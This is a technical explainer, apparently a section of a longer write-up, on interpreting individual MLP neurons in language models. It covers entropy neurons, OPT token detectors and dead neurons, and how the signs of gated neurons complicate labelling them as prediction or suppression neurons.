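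When the term with $n \cdot w_{out}$ is negative, a moderate activation shortens the residual stream and makes the model more confident. This probably explains why Gurnee and colleagues found that activating neuron 2882 in the second-to-last layer of GPT-2 medium lowers the entropy. This neuron's output vector points almost opposite to that of neuron 945, with a cosine similarity of −0.886. Gurnee and colleagues also saw cases where a higher activation of neuron 945 lowered the entropy, which the same term could explain.

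The table compares the effects of three idealised neurons on the same prediction. The partition neuron multiplies the odds of a leading space by $e$, the frequency neuron multiplies the odds of the two common tokens over the two rare ones by $e$, and the entropy neuron shrinks the logits to 71 percent of their original size.

| Token | Before | Partition neuron | Frequency neuron | Entropy neuron |
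|---|---|---|---|---|
| " the" (common) | 0.500 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.423 |
| " walrus" (rare) | 0.200 | 0.247 | 0.091 | 0.221 |
| "," (common) | 0.200 | 0.091 | 0.247 | 0.221 |
| "fish" (rare) | 0.100 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.135 |

### What the projection misses

A projection assumes a fixed divisor, and Stolfo and colleagues measured how much it misses as a result. They replaced neurons' activations with their averages on 25,600 tokens of web text, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. For 100 random neurons in GPT-2 small, the two effects on the loss were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the two effects were very different, and in some cases the effect with the divisor frozen was only a small fraction of the effect with it free.

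The normalisation accounted for about 80 percent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30 to 40 percent in the Pythia and Gemma models.

An entropy neuron's top tokens, skew and kurtosis don't reveal any of this. They don't depend on the size of the projection, so they describe the small effects that remain outside the null space. If a few tokens stand out among these effects, the neuron could be mistaken for a suppression neuron.

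Variance helps if one also checks the length of the output vector. Stolfo and colleagues look for neurons with large weights whose cosines have low variance. In GPT-2 small, the cosines for a random direction have a variance of about 0.0013, so a neuron with a variance far below this writes little to the directions that affect the logits.

### Effects on confidence

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 small mostly acts as a hedge against confident errors. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at the average, the loss fell slightly where the model was right and rose sharply where it was confidently wrong. In one text, the neuron fired at "Mes", where the model wrongly predicted "otherapy" next, and reduced the resulting spike in loss.

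This neuron has a larger effect on repeated text, where the model can predict the next token by copying. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and capped the neuron during the second copy at its average from the first. This lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70 percent, and by up to 20 percent for shorter repetitions in ordinary web text. Part of the neuron's activation comes from an attention head that detects repetition. Disabling that head reduced the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4.

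Baroni and colleagues tested the mechanism by removing normalisation from GPT-2 medium and briefly retraining it. Removing any of the three main entropy neurons increased the loss in the original model but had no effect in the retrained one. Without normalisation, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53 and the model became overconfident. Retraining alone weakened the neurons somewhat in a control model that kept its normalisation. Baroni and colleagues suspect that losing the entropy neurons explains only part of the overconfidence.

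*INTRYGUE* (2026) reports that replacing the activations of 30 entropy neurons with their averages lowered the entropy of answers to reading-comprehension questions, while doing the same to 50 random neurons had almost no effect. According to *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), removing entropy neurons makes models switch between information in the prompt and knowledge from training more often than removing random neurons does. Pure rescaling can't change which token ranks first, so if the models in that study always chose their top token, the switches must come from some other effect of these neurons.

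*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examined whether entropy neurons explain why chat models differ in confidence from their base models. It found largely the same entropy neurons in both, with similar weights, and concluded that they can't explain the difference. But this compares only the weights. The same neurons could fire more or less strongly after post-training, which would change their effect on the normalisation.

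## Token detectors that write against their own input, and neurons that never fire

A neuron's weights don't show how often it fires, or on what text, so in 2023 Voita and colleagues measured firing directly. They ran models from Meta's OPT family, with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, on more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, mathematics, forum posts and code, and recorded only whether each neuron was on or off. OPT suits this method because its neurons use ReLU, so a neuron that is off adds nothing to the residual stream. Voita and colleagues loaded one layer at a time, which let them study even the 66-billion-parameter model on a single GPU.

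"Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional" reports that many neurons in the early layers respond to one particular word, and that most of these neurons push the residual stream away from that word. It also reports that in some layers most neurons never fired.

### How to find a token detector

A token detector is a neuron that fires on a few specific tokens, whatever comes before them. Voita and colleagues looked for such neurons in the first half of each model, in three steps:

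1. Keep the neurons for which one to five tokens account for at least 95 percent of all activations.
2. For each of these neurons, collect the tokens on which it fires at least 95 percent of the time.
3. Keep the neuron if the collected tokens together account for at least 95 percent of its activations.

If $T$ is the set of collected tokens, a detector satisfies

$$P(\text{fires} \mid t) \geq 0.95 \ \text{ for every } t \in T, \qquad P(t \in T \mid \text{fires}) \geq 0.95$$

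The condition on the left excludes neurons that depend on context, such as one that fires on "bank" only in texts about money. The condition on the right excludes neurons that fire on "bank" and on many other things. (The counts leave out the marker token at the start of each text, which causes most of the activations of many neurons.)

The 66-billion-parameter model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 percent of its neurons. Most respond to variants of a single word, which differ in capitalisation, ending or leading space. No layer has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but each layer covers mostly different tokens from the layers before it. Over 10,000 tokens, about a fifth of OPT's vocabulary, therefore have a detector. Smaller models have fewer detectors, and only models with at least 13 billion parameters have many in the first layer.

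### The "school" neuron

Neuron 23921 in layer 10 of the 66-billion-parameter model fires on " school", " School", " schools", " schooling" and a few other forms. (The list has seven tokens, presumably because rare forms can pass the second step without being among the five that matter in the first.) These are some of the highest and lowest values in its projection:

| Raised token | Value | Lowered token | Value |
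|---|---|---|---|
| "girl" | 0.10 | " School" | −0.15 |
| "boy" | 0.09 | " SCHOOL" | −0.15 |
| "House" | 0.09 | "School" | −0.14 |
| " district" | 0.09 | " school" | −0.13 |

The raised tokens are plausible continuations of "school", as in "schoolgirl" or "school district". The seven lowest tokens are all forms of "school" itself. Someone who read only the top of the list could describe well what the neuron predicts but would miss the values at the bottom, which are larger in magnitude.

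Similarly, one detector fires on "title", raises "holder" and lowers "title", and another fires on "weather" and raises "patterns" and "conditions". The lowered tokens aren't always the triggers, though. A neuron that fires on "he", "him" and "himself" has its lowest values on forms of "his", which are not on its list of triggers.

These projections have a tail on each side, and the tails' contributions to the skew can cancel. The rule Gurnee and colleagues used for GPT-2 might therefore not label the "school" neuron a suppression neuron, even though the neuron consistently lowers the logits of a small, coherent set of tokens.

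For over 80 percent of the token detectors, the output vector points away from the triggering tokens. ReLU activations are never negative, so when such a neuron fires, it directly lowers its triggers' logits. But the 80 percent figure is hard to judge without a baseline, because a component shared by all token vectors can make almost all of a neuron's projection negative. A trigger's rank in the projection would be better evidence, and by that standard the "school" neuron is a clear case. Voita and colleagues note that other detectors don't always have their triggers at the very bottom.

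### Erasing the input or lowering the next word

Voita and colleagues conclude that the model explicitly removes the identity of the current token. When the input token is "school", the residual stream at that position starts as the embedding of "school" and must become a prediction of the next token. The usual view had been that other updates gradually obscure the current token's identity. Voita and colleagues call their detectors the first example, to their knowledge, of a mechanism specialised in removing information.

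Elhage and colleagues had already reported hints of something similar in 2021. They saw neurons whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, and suggested that these neurons do "memory management", clearing space in the residual stream for later layers.

The same projection could instead mean that the neuron makes "school" less likely as the next word. OPT's weights can't settle this, because its input and output embeddings are tied by default, according to Hugging Face's *OPT* documentation. To see why, take the projection ratio, which Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, use to measure how much of one vector is present in another. For the residual stream $x$ and the embedding $e$ of " school" it is

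$$\text{PR}(x, e) = \frac{x \cdot e}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

When the neuron adds $a\,w_{out}$ to the stream, the ratio changes by

$$\frac{a\,(w_{out} \cdot e)}{\lVert e \rVert^2} = \frac{a\,z}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

where $z$ is the value of " school" in the neuron's projection. Apart from the final normalisation, the direct change in the token's logit is $a\,z$. In a tied model, these are the same number up to a fixed factor, so a neuron can't directly lower a token's logit without also subtracting some of its embedding.

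Suppose the embedding has a squared length of 1 and is fully present in the stream, so the ratio starts at 1. With $z = -0.13$, an activation of 5 lowers the ratio to 0.35, and an activation of 10 lowers it to −0.3. Erasing the embedding only requires lowering the ratio to 0, but going below 0 might serve to lower the next-word score.

Part of the disagreement disappears in a tied model, where removing the old token's leftover embedding to prevent a repetition also lowers that token's score. The remaining question is whether the neuron helps mainly because later layers work better without that embedding or because a lower score for "school" improves the final prediction.

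For the "school" neuron the evidence points both ways. The 66-billion-parameter model has 64 layers, so a neuron in layer 10 is far from the output, and later layers can undo whatever it does to the logits. That favours erasing. But the same output vector raises "girl" and "district", which only makes sense as a prediction, and if one end of the projection is about the next token, the other end could be too. (The late suppression neurons in other models have the same ambiguity.)

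Three experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Find token detectors in an untied model and project their output vectors onto both embedding matrices. Lopardo and colleagues found that a token's input and output vectors have an average cosine similarity of only 0.012 in the untied OLMo-1B and −0.001 in Pythia-2.8B, so a neuron can easily oppose one without opposing the other. This works best in the first few layers, before the model has had much chance to re-encode the token in new directions.
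- Measure the projection ratio on real text, before and after the neuron acts. If the neuron erases, the ratio should fall towards zero and stop there.
- Remove the neuron's output only from what later layers read, and then only from the final logits. If the neuron's main role is to erase, the first removal should do more damage to the predictions.

### Later evidence on erasure

The closest later tests concern other models and components. Janiak and colleagues found clear erasure by attention heads in a small, untied four-layer model. One first-layer head writes a vector that stays in the residual stream until the third layer, where six of the eight heads write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91 percent of it. To check that the six heads were responding to this vector, the researchers subtracted it from the content those heads could copy. The projection ratio after the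 third layer's attention was then 0.91, compared with 0.12 normally.

This erasure also made logit readings misleading. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the first-layer head seemed to favour " bottom" over " top" just as much as it did when the researchers fed it unrelated text, so this apparent effect didn't depend on the prompt. Across ordinary text, the erasing heads cancelled an average of about 61 percent of the first head's apparent contribution. A reader who looked only at the erasing heads' effects on the logits could mistake this erasure for suppression of particular words.

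The subtraction test would not work for OPT's token detectors. Researchers can change what an attention head copies without changing where it attends, but a token detector's activation depends on a single weighted sum of its inputs. Hiding "school" from the detector would switch it off whether it serves to erase the token or to lower its logit.

Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, looked directly for the loss of token information. They trained linear classifiers to recover the current token and its neighbours from the residual stream after each layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers on the last token of a multi-token word or name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", but not on other tokens.

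So token identity can fade quickly, but in these models it fades mainly where several tokens combine into one unit. If Llama had detectors that removed ordinary words like "school", the classifiers should have become worse at identifying those words too. Llama's gated neurons may work differently from OPT's. In the 12 gated models in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, neurons in early-middle layers mostly strengthen what they detect, and depletion neurons, which weaken it, tend to come later.

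Removing a token's embedding does not necessarily remove the information about which token it was. A neuron that fires only on forms of "school" adds a vector that also identifies the word, and later layers could use that vector instead. If the neuron subtracts too much, it leaves a negative multiple of the embedding, from which a linear classifier could recover the word just as easily. The information is gone only if the residual stream ends up as it would after some other token.

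The OPT data therefore support the claim that most token detectors write against the embeddings of their triggers, which is narrower than the claim Voita and colleagues make. To show that the detectors remove the token's identity, researchers would have to train classifiers on OPT's residual stream and compare the classifiers' accuracy with the detectors on and off. Even then, the detectors could explain the loss of token identity only for tokens that have a detector, about a fifth of the vocabulary in the 66-billion-parameter model.

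### Neurons that never fire

Voita and colleagues call neurons that never fire "dead". To count them, they used more than 20 million tokens and added court opinions, medical abstracts, parliamentary debates and programming questions to the data. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70 percent of the neurons, or more than 25,000 of 36,864, stayed at zero on every token.

All the dead neurons were in the first half of the models, and larger models had more of them. The exception was the 350-million-parameter model, which had none. It normalises the residual stream after each attention and MLP layer, whereas the other OPT models normalise it before, and this difference may explain why it had no dead neurons.

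Some of these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to occur in the sample, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. OPT's training data had 180 billion tokens, about 9,000 times as many as the sample. Suppose a neuron fires on average once in 20 million tokens, independently at each position. It would have a 37 percent chance of never firing in a sample of that size, but would fire about 9,000 times over the training data. It's hard to believe that 25,000 neurons in one layer are all this specialised.

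The weights can prove that certain neurons are dead. The normalised residual stream has a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is its number of dimensions. After merging the normalisation's fixed scale and shift into the input weights $w_{in}$ and bias $b$, a ReLU neuron can never fire on any text if

$$b + \sqrt{d}\,\lVert w_{in} \rVert \leq 0$$

This test is strict. A neuron could fail it and still never fire on real text, because real text doesn't produce every possible direction in the residual stream.

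A dead neuron still has an output vector, so its projection has a sign for every token, a skew and a kurtosis. If the projection's lowest values are all on years, the neuron looks like a year suppressor, but it never lowers any logits. While a ReLU neuron is off, its weights get no gradient. Weight decay can shrink them, but this doesn't change the skew or the kurtosis.

That projection probably depends on when the neuron died. A neuron that died near the start of training should point in a nearly random direction, which gives an unremarkable projection. One that died later could keep a peaked projection it learned while active. Early death seems to be common, at least in one experiment. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) describes a model that had stopped using about 30 percent of its neurons a tenth of the way through training. The researchers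 could switch these neurons off for the rest of training.

If most dead neurons have random-looking projections, they won't add many false suppression neurons to a count. They will still distort the percentages. Suppose a layer has 36,864 neurons, of which 70 percent are dead and 200 are working suppression neurons. Those 200 make up 0.5 percent of all neurons in the layer but 1.8 percent of the neurons that fire.

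### Dead neurons in newer models

Later measurements define dead neurons differently, because most newer activation functions rarely return exactly zero. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) count a neuron in models with these newer functions as dead if its activation stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on all their data (questions, film reviews and online comments). They examined the first, middle and last layers of several models. OPT-6.7B and Phi-2 had many dead neurons in the first layer, while Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen 2.5 models had almost none in any layer examined.

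The cut-off of 0.1 is somewhat arbitrary. A small activation can matter if the output vector is long, and in a gated neuron a small gate value can still be multiplied by a large linear term. A GeLU neuron that always stayed at −0.15 would count as alive.

Gated models can have dead neurons too. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) trace some of them to Muon, an increasingly popular training algorithm. Muon rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole, so a neuron with small gradients keeps getting small updates, learns slowly and may eventually stop contributing. The researchers call a neuron dead if its share of the update is less than 1 percent of the average in both sets of input weights and its typical activation is below 5 percent of the layer's median.

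By this definition, about 5,630 of the 524,288 neurons in Rnj-1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Essential AI, are dead. Most are in the early layers, and after layer ten the share of dead neurons is consistently below 0.1 percent. Dewulf and colleagues repeated the count on two web datasets, code and mathematics, and more than 99 percent of the dead neurons were the same each time. Few of them, then, are probably specialists for one kind of text, although some may respond to very rare triggers. They call these results preliminary because in a finished model it is hard to tell a dead neuron from one that has stopped changing.

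| Model | Part of the model | Dead neurons | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-66B | some early layers | over 70% | always zero |
| OPT-6.7B | first layer | 23.4% | always zero |
| OPT-6.7B | last layer | 0.14% | always zero |
| Phi-2 | first layer | 21.5% | always within ±0.1 |
| Phi-2 | last layer | 0.01% | always within ±0.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | first layer | 0.05% | always within ±0.1 |
| Rnj-1 | all layers | 1.1% | weak updates and activations |
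| Laguna-XS.2 | first layer | 28.6% | weak updates and activations |

The percentages aren't directly comparable, but in every model with many dead neurons, those neurons are concentrated in early layers. (Laguna-XS.2 is a mixture-of-experts model, and its first layer is its only ordinary MLP layer.) How many neurons die also depends on the training method. Dewulf and colleagues prevented neuron death in their own training runs by making the updates to all neurons in a layer equally large.

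### Counting suppression neurons from weights alone

A neuron's vocabulary projection describes what the neuron would do if it fired. Dead neurons, which never fire, are probably a minor problem in late layers. In Phi-2, for example, almost every neuron in the last layer is alive, so dead neurons can't explain why Lad and colleagues found so many late suppression neurons in Phi models. A count of suppression neurons in the early layers of a model like OPT-66B is much less reliable, because most of the neurons in a layer may be dead.

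Even when a neuron fires, its projection may reveal little about its role. While counting dead neurons, Voita and colleagues noticed neurons that fire only at the first few positions of a text. They then searched for neurons whose firing depends strongly on position, and found them in every OPT model they studied. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten such neurons switch on and off in regular bands that together cover all 2,048 positions. Their output vectors don't seem to correspond to any meaningful set of tokens, though each one's projection still has a most negative token and a skew.

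Researchers counting suppression neurons should therefore include only those that fire somewhere in a large and varied sample of text, and report how often and how strongly they fire. A neuron that lowers the logits of years by 0.5 at one position in a hundred probably affects the model's output more overall than one that lowers them by 5 at one position in ten million, but each adds one to a count based on weights.

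## Neurons whose activation can be negative

In GPT-2 and OPT, strong activations are always positive, so a neuron lowers the logits of tokens in a long tail on the low side of its projection. In Llama, Qwen, Gemma, OLMo and most other current open models, a neuron can fire just as strongly with a negative activation, which raises the logits of those tokens.

### Two terms and four combinations of signs

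A SwiGLU neuron adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x)\,w_{out}$$

Here $x$ is the normalised residual stream, $g = w_{gate} \cdot x$ is the gate term and $h = w_{in} \cdot x$ is the linear term, so the activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,h$. For large positive $g$, $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ is close to $g$. As $g$ decreases below zero, $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near $g = -1.28$, then rises back towards zero, reaching about −0.0005 at $g = -10$. Gemma's GEGLU neurons work the same way, with GeLU in place of Swish.

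Take a gated neuron whose projection has a value of −0.5 for some token. The direct effect on the token's logit depends on both terms:

| Gate term | Linear term | Activation | Change in the token's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 | −2.86 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 | +2.86 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.54 | +0.27 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 | −0.27 |

When the gate term is positive (the gate is "open"), the sign of the linear term determines which way the neuron pushes. When the gate term is slightly negative, the direction reverses. For the same linear term, the reversed effect is at most a tenth as large as the effect at a gate term of 3. But the linear term can be large, so a neuron with a slightly negative gate term can still have an activation of 1 or 2.

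### The flip symmetry

Reversing both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour exactly as it was, because the two minus signs cancel:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,(-h)\,(-w_{out}) = \mathrm{Swish}(g)\,h\,w_{out}$$

However, the flip changes the sign of the projection for every token in the vocabulary, which reverses its skew. Under the rule that Gurnee and colleagues used for GPT-2, a prediction neuron therefore becomes a suppression neuron, or vice versa, even though the model's output stays the same for every possible text.

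ReLU and GeLU neurons have no such twin, since reversing their input weights makes them fire on different text. Reversing $w_{gate}$ also changes a SwiGLU neuron, because Swish is 2.86 at 3 but only −0.14 at −3.

The initial weights usually come from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, and common training algorithms treat a weight and its negative alike. Each neuron should therefore be equally likely to end up as either twin, with positive or negative skew. OLMo-7B has 1,729 neurons above the strict kurtosis cut-off described earlier, so about 865 of them, give or take 40, should have a negative skew. Counting suppression neurons by skew alone would label about half of the peaked neurons in any gated model as suppression neurons, whatever those neurons do.

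### Enrichment and depletion

In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) examined how the direction a neuron writes relates to the directions it detects. They computed the cosine similarities between $w_{gate}$, $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ for every neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The computation requires no text and takes less than a minute per model.

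The flip reverses the sign of two of these cosines, but not of $\cos(w_{in}, w_{out})$, so only that one has a sign with a meaning of its own. Gerstner and Schütze use it, together with the size of $\cos(w_{gate}, w_{out})$, to define six classes, with a cut-off of 0.5:

| Class | cos(w_in, w_out) | Size of cos(w_gate, w_out) | What the neuron does when its gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | strengthens a direction it detects |
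| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | the same, if a separate gate condition holds |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | weakens a direction it detects |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | the same, if a separate gate condition holds |
| Proportional change | in between | above 0.5 | writes along the gate's direction, with a sign and size set by the linear term |
| Orthogonal output | in between | below 0.5 | writes a direction it does not detect |

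Depletion is easy to confuse with suppression. Suppose $w_{in}$ points along the token "review", $w_{out}$ points the opposite way, and the gate responds to something else, such as whether a verb should come next. This is a conditional depletion neuron. When the gate term is positive, the neuron lowers the logit of "review" if the residual stream has a positive component along that token's direction. If the component is negative, the linear term is also negative and the neuron raises the logit. Both effects move the component towards zero. When the gate term is slightly negative, the effects reverse and the neuron moves the component further from zero.

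In all 12 models, the median of $\cos(w_{in}, w_{out})$ is positive in the early layers and negative at the end. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of neurons write along a direction they detect, and in layers 7 to 11 as many as half do. More than 80 percent of these are conditional enrichment neurons. Depletion neurons appear mostly in the last few layers. Conditional depletion neurons, in models that have them, tend to appear somewhat earlier. In OLMo-1B, for example, they make up 17 percent of the neurons in layer 9 of 16.

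Strong depletion can be rare even when the median is negative. In OLMo-7B, only 0.24 percent of neurons count as depletion neurons and 3.5 percent as conditional depletion neurons. Cosines close to 1 or −1 are also very rare, so a neuron usually writes something related to what it detects rather than an exact copy or its exact opposite.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that depletion neurons carry out the "residual sharpening" that Lad and colleagues proposed for the last layers. The neurons' positions fit this suggestion, but the evidence comes from weights alone, and the paper leaves ablation tests to future work. It also notes that older models differ. In GPT-2, neurons with opposed input and output weights are mostly in earlier layers, as are OPT's token detectors.

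### A rule for telling prediction from suppression

To label a gated neuron from its weights, one has to guess the usual sign of its activation. Gerstner and Schütze take the guess from $\cos(w_{in}, w_{gate})$. For neurons above their kurtosis cut-off, the label depends on the sign of

$$\cos(w_{in}, w_{gate}) \cdot \text{skew}$$

A neuron is a prediction neuron if the product is positive and a suppression neuron if it is negative. The flip reverses the sign of both factors, which leaves the product unchanged, so twins at least get the same label.

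The idea is that if $w_{in}$ and $w_{gate}$ point in similar directions, an input that opens the gate will usually make the linear term positive too. This can be worked out for an idealised residual stream that varies equally in all directions around zero. With $c$ for the cosine between the two vectors, the chance that the activation is positive when the gate is open is

$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{gate open}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}$$

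This gives 75 percent for $c = 0.7$ but only 53 percent for $c = 0.1$. Most neurons in the models studied have a $c$ close to zero, so for them the rule is little better than guessing. Gerstner and Schütze describe the predicted sign as not very trustworthy.

Across many neurons the rule does pick up something. If the product were noise, the labels would split evenly, but in OLMo-7B prediction neurons outnumber suppression neurons by about three to one. The split also differs greatly between classes (the table counts borderline variants with their main class):

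| Class | All neurons | Prediction | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 826 | 203 |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 62 | 0 |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 136 | 206 |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 87 | 1 |
| Depletion | 847 | 187 | 0 |
| Enrichment | 260 | 21 | 0 |

The two depletion rows are relevant to the idea that late suppression corrects overconfidence. The simplest neuron that could do this would use $w_{in}$ to detect that the model is predicting a token, and lower that token's logit in proportion. Such a neuron would count as a depletion or conditional depletion neuron with the label "suppression", and OLMo-7B has exactly one. The other 274 peaked neurons in these rows instead detect that the model disfavors a token, and raise that token's logit.

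The correction idea could still hold for gated models. Half of the suppression neurons are proportional change neurons, which could detect the token with the gate instead. An orthogonal output neuron could respond to other evidence that the token is likely. The kurtosis cut-off is also so strict that it excludes neurons that act on whole categories, such as years.

### Checking the rule on six neurons

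Gerstner and Schütze chose one neuron from each class for its very peaked projection and examined it in detail on 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. Their data allow a small test of the sign rule. The first number in each neuron's name is its layer, counted from 0 to 31.

| Neuron | Token in the tail | cos(w_in, w_gate) | Rule's label | Strongest positive activation | Strongest negative activation | Effect on the token at the strongest activation |
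|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | "review" (high end) | 0.53 | prediction | 13.75 | −2.25 | raises |
| 28.9766 | "well" (high end) | 0.48 | prediction | 18.63 | −3.66 | raises |
| 29.10900 | "these" (high end) | 0.50 | prediction | 12.79 | −2.18 | raises |
| 30.10972 | "when" (low end) | −0.45 | prediction | 2.67 | −6.14 | raises |
| 29.4180 | "there" (high end) | −0.03 | suppression | 14.41 | −2.31 | raises |
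| 31.9634 | "again" (low end) | −0.72 | prediction | 5.12 | −3.48 | lowers |

The rule gets the stronger effect right for four of the six. It fails on neuron 29.4180, which Gerstner and Schütze picked as the clearest suppression neuron in the model. The label is based on a cosine of −0.03, which implies a positive activation in 49 percent of open-gate cases, when a cosine of zero would imply 50 percent. The neuron's strongest activation is positive and comes after "here or", where it promotes "there". If the clearest case is a promoter, the count of 410 suppression neurons in the model is not very reliable.

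Neuron 31.9634 is a worse failure in one respect, because its cosine is the largest of the six, so the rule should have been most reliable for it.

### "Again"

Neuron 31.9634 is in OLMo-7B's last layer, so its projection gives its whole effect on the logits, apart from the final normalisation. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) examined it again in *GLUScope*, using a tool that records the signs of the gate term and the linear term separately. For every neuron in the model, the tool counts how often each of the four sign combinations occurs in 45,734 texts and stores the 16 texts with the strongest activations for each combination.

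In this later work, the neuron's $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ have the opposite signs from the 2025 paper. "Again" has moved from the low end of the projection to the high end, and the extreme activations have changed from 5.12 and −3.48 to −5.12 and 3.48. The neuron's behaviour is the same, but a reader who classified it by skew would call it a suppression neuron in one paper and a prediction neuron in the other. The next table uses the newer signs.

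| Gate term | Linear term | Share of positions | Direct effect on "again" | Where the strongest activations occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | lowers | before adverbs such as "meanwhile", "instead" and "later" |
| negative | negative | 17.3% | raises | where "again" is plausible, as after "once" |
| positive | positive | under 15% | raises | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | under 15% | lowers | no clear pattern |

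With these signs, the cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{gate}$ is 0.72, so the idealised formula predicts a negative linear term in about 25 percent of open-gate cases, but the shares in the table imply at least 82 percent. The difference is probably because a real residual stream has a large constant part rather than varying around zero. This constant part can make a neuron's linear term negative on most inputs, regardless of the angle between its two input vectors.

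The activations that are easiest to interpret are also the weakest. Where "again" is a good continuation, the gate term is slightly negative and the linear term is also negative, so their product is a positive activation of at most 1.58. A tool that stored only the largest positive activations would have shown the unrelated texts instead, such as one where the neuron fires on "door" and the next word is "often". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that in those cases the residual stream has moved away from "again" for unrelated reasons, and the neuron is correcting for this.

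A weak activation can change the predictions more than a strong one if it occurs where the affected token is already fairly likely. Suppose each unit of activation adds 0.5 to the logit of "again". Where "again" has a probability of 0.3, an activation of 1.58 raises it to about 0.49. Where its probability is 0.001, an activation of −5.12 lowers it by less than 0.001. So the neuron's main effect on the predictions could be to raise the probability of "again", even though it lowers it at most positions. Nobody has tested this by removing one kind of activation and keeping the others.

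### "When"

Neuron 30.10972, in the second-to-last layer, has "when" at the low end of its vocabulary projection under the 2025 paper's sign convention. Its gate vector also points away from "when", so the gate opens if the residual stream leans away from that word. Its linear term is negative if the stream contains time-related tokens such as "timing" and "dates", and positive if the stream leans away from them.

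If "when" is absent but the context concerns time, the activation is negative and the neuron raises "when". If the context doesn't concern time either, the activation is positive and the neuron lowers "when" further. The skew alone would suggest a suppression neuron, but the neuron raises "when" more strongly than it lowers it: its most negative activation is −6.14, and its most positive is 2.67.

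In the strongest example, the neuron raises "when" after "puts you on multiple webpages at", where the text oddly continues with "as soon as". Many of its other strong activations fall on "at" in places that call for "at once". Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the model learned from machine-paraphrased web pages in which "when" and "as soon as" replaced "once". The vocabulary projection correctly identifies the word the neuron raises, but finding this probable reason requires reading the texts.

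### A neuron that fires strongly in one direction only

Some gated neurons have only one usable sign. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" to the residual stream both for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

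This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the reverse of its output vector. Positive activations occur only with a negative gate term, which keeps them weak. If the ordinary projection shows the same content as the variant of the logit lens that Shone and Dunlap used, "John" is among its bottom tokens. Someone who read only the top tokens would then miss the name, and someone who assumed the bottom tokens were suppressed would get the effect backwards. Flipping the signs of $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ would turn this into an ordinary promoting neuron that behaves much like one in GPT-2.

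An automated description of when the neuron activates, of the kind common in earlier work, does not mention "John" at all. (Shone and Dunlap use the case in an argument about whether neurons stand for single concepts.)

### Strong activations at both extremes

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire partly answer how much of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's work depends on negative activations. This mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its MLP blocks, called experts, for each token. When the researchers zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' neuron activations in each pass through the model, its loss rose by only 2.9 percent. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, this meant keeping 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and leaving one always-active expert untouched.

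Tigges and colleagues report that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. The low extreme is therefore part of a neuron's normal working range, and ranking texts only by positive activation leaves it out.

Tigges and colleagues also link double-negative activations to restoring reasoning in the thinned-out model. These are presumably activations where the gate and linear terms are both negative, as when neuron 31.9634 raises "again". Selecting activations by strength would tend to remove them, because Swish never goes below −0.28. If removing them damages reasoning, the average loss can rise only slightly even when something important has been removed.

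In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, also from Goodfire, Cammarata assesses a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them poles. This is clearly better than reading only the positive side, but each pole of a gated neuron still mixes two situations. For example, the positive pole of neuron 31.9634 combines strong activations that have no clear pattern with weak ones that clearly concern "again".

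### Do small negative gate values matter?

The texts for "again" show a correlation. An experiment by Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, provides causal evidence that negative gate terms can matter, though for a different set of neurons. The pre-activation is the number that enters the activation function, which in a gated neuron is the gate term. Kong and colleagues set it to zero whenever it was negative and left it alone otherwise:

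$$g' = \max(g, 0)$$

A gated neuron treated this way contributes nothing when its gate term is negative, and behaves normally when it is positive.

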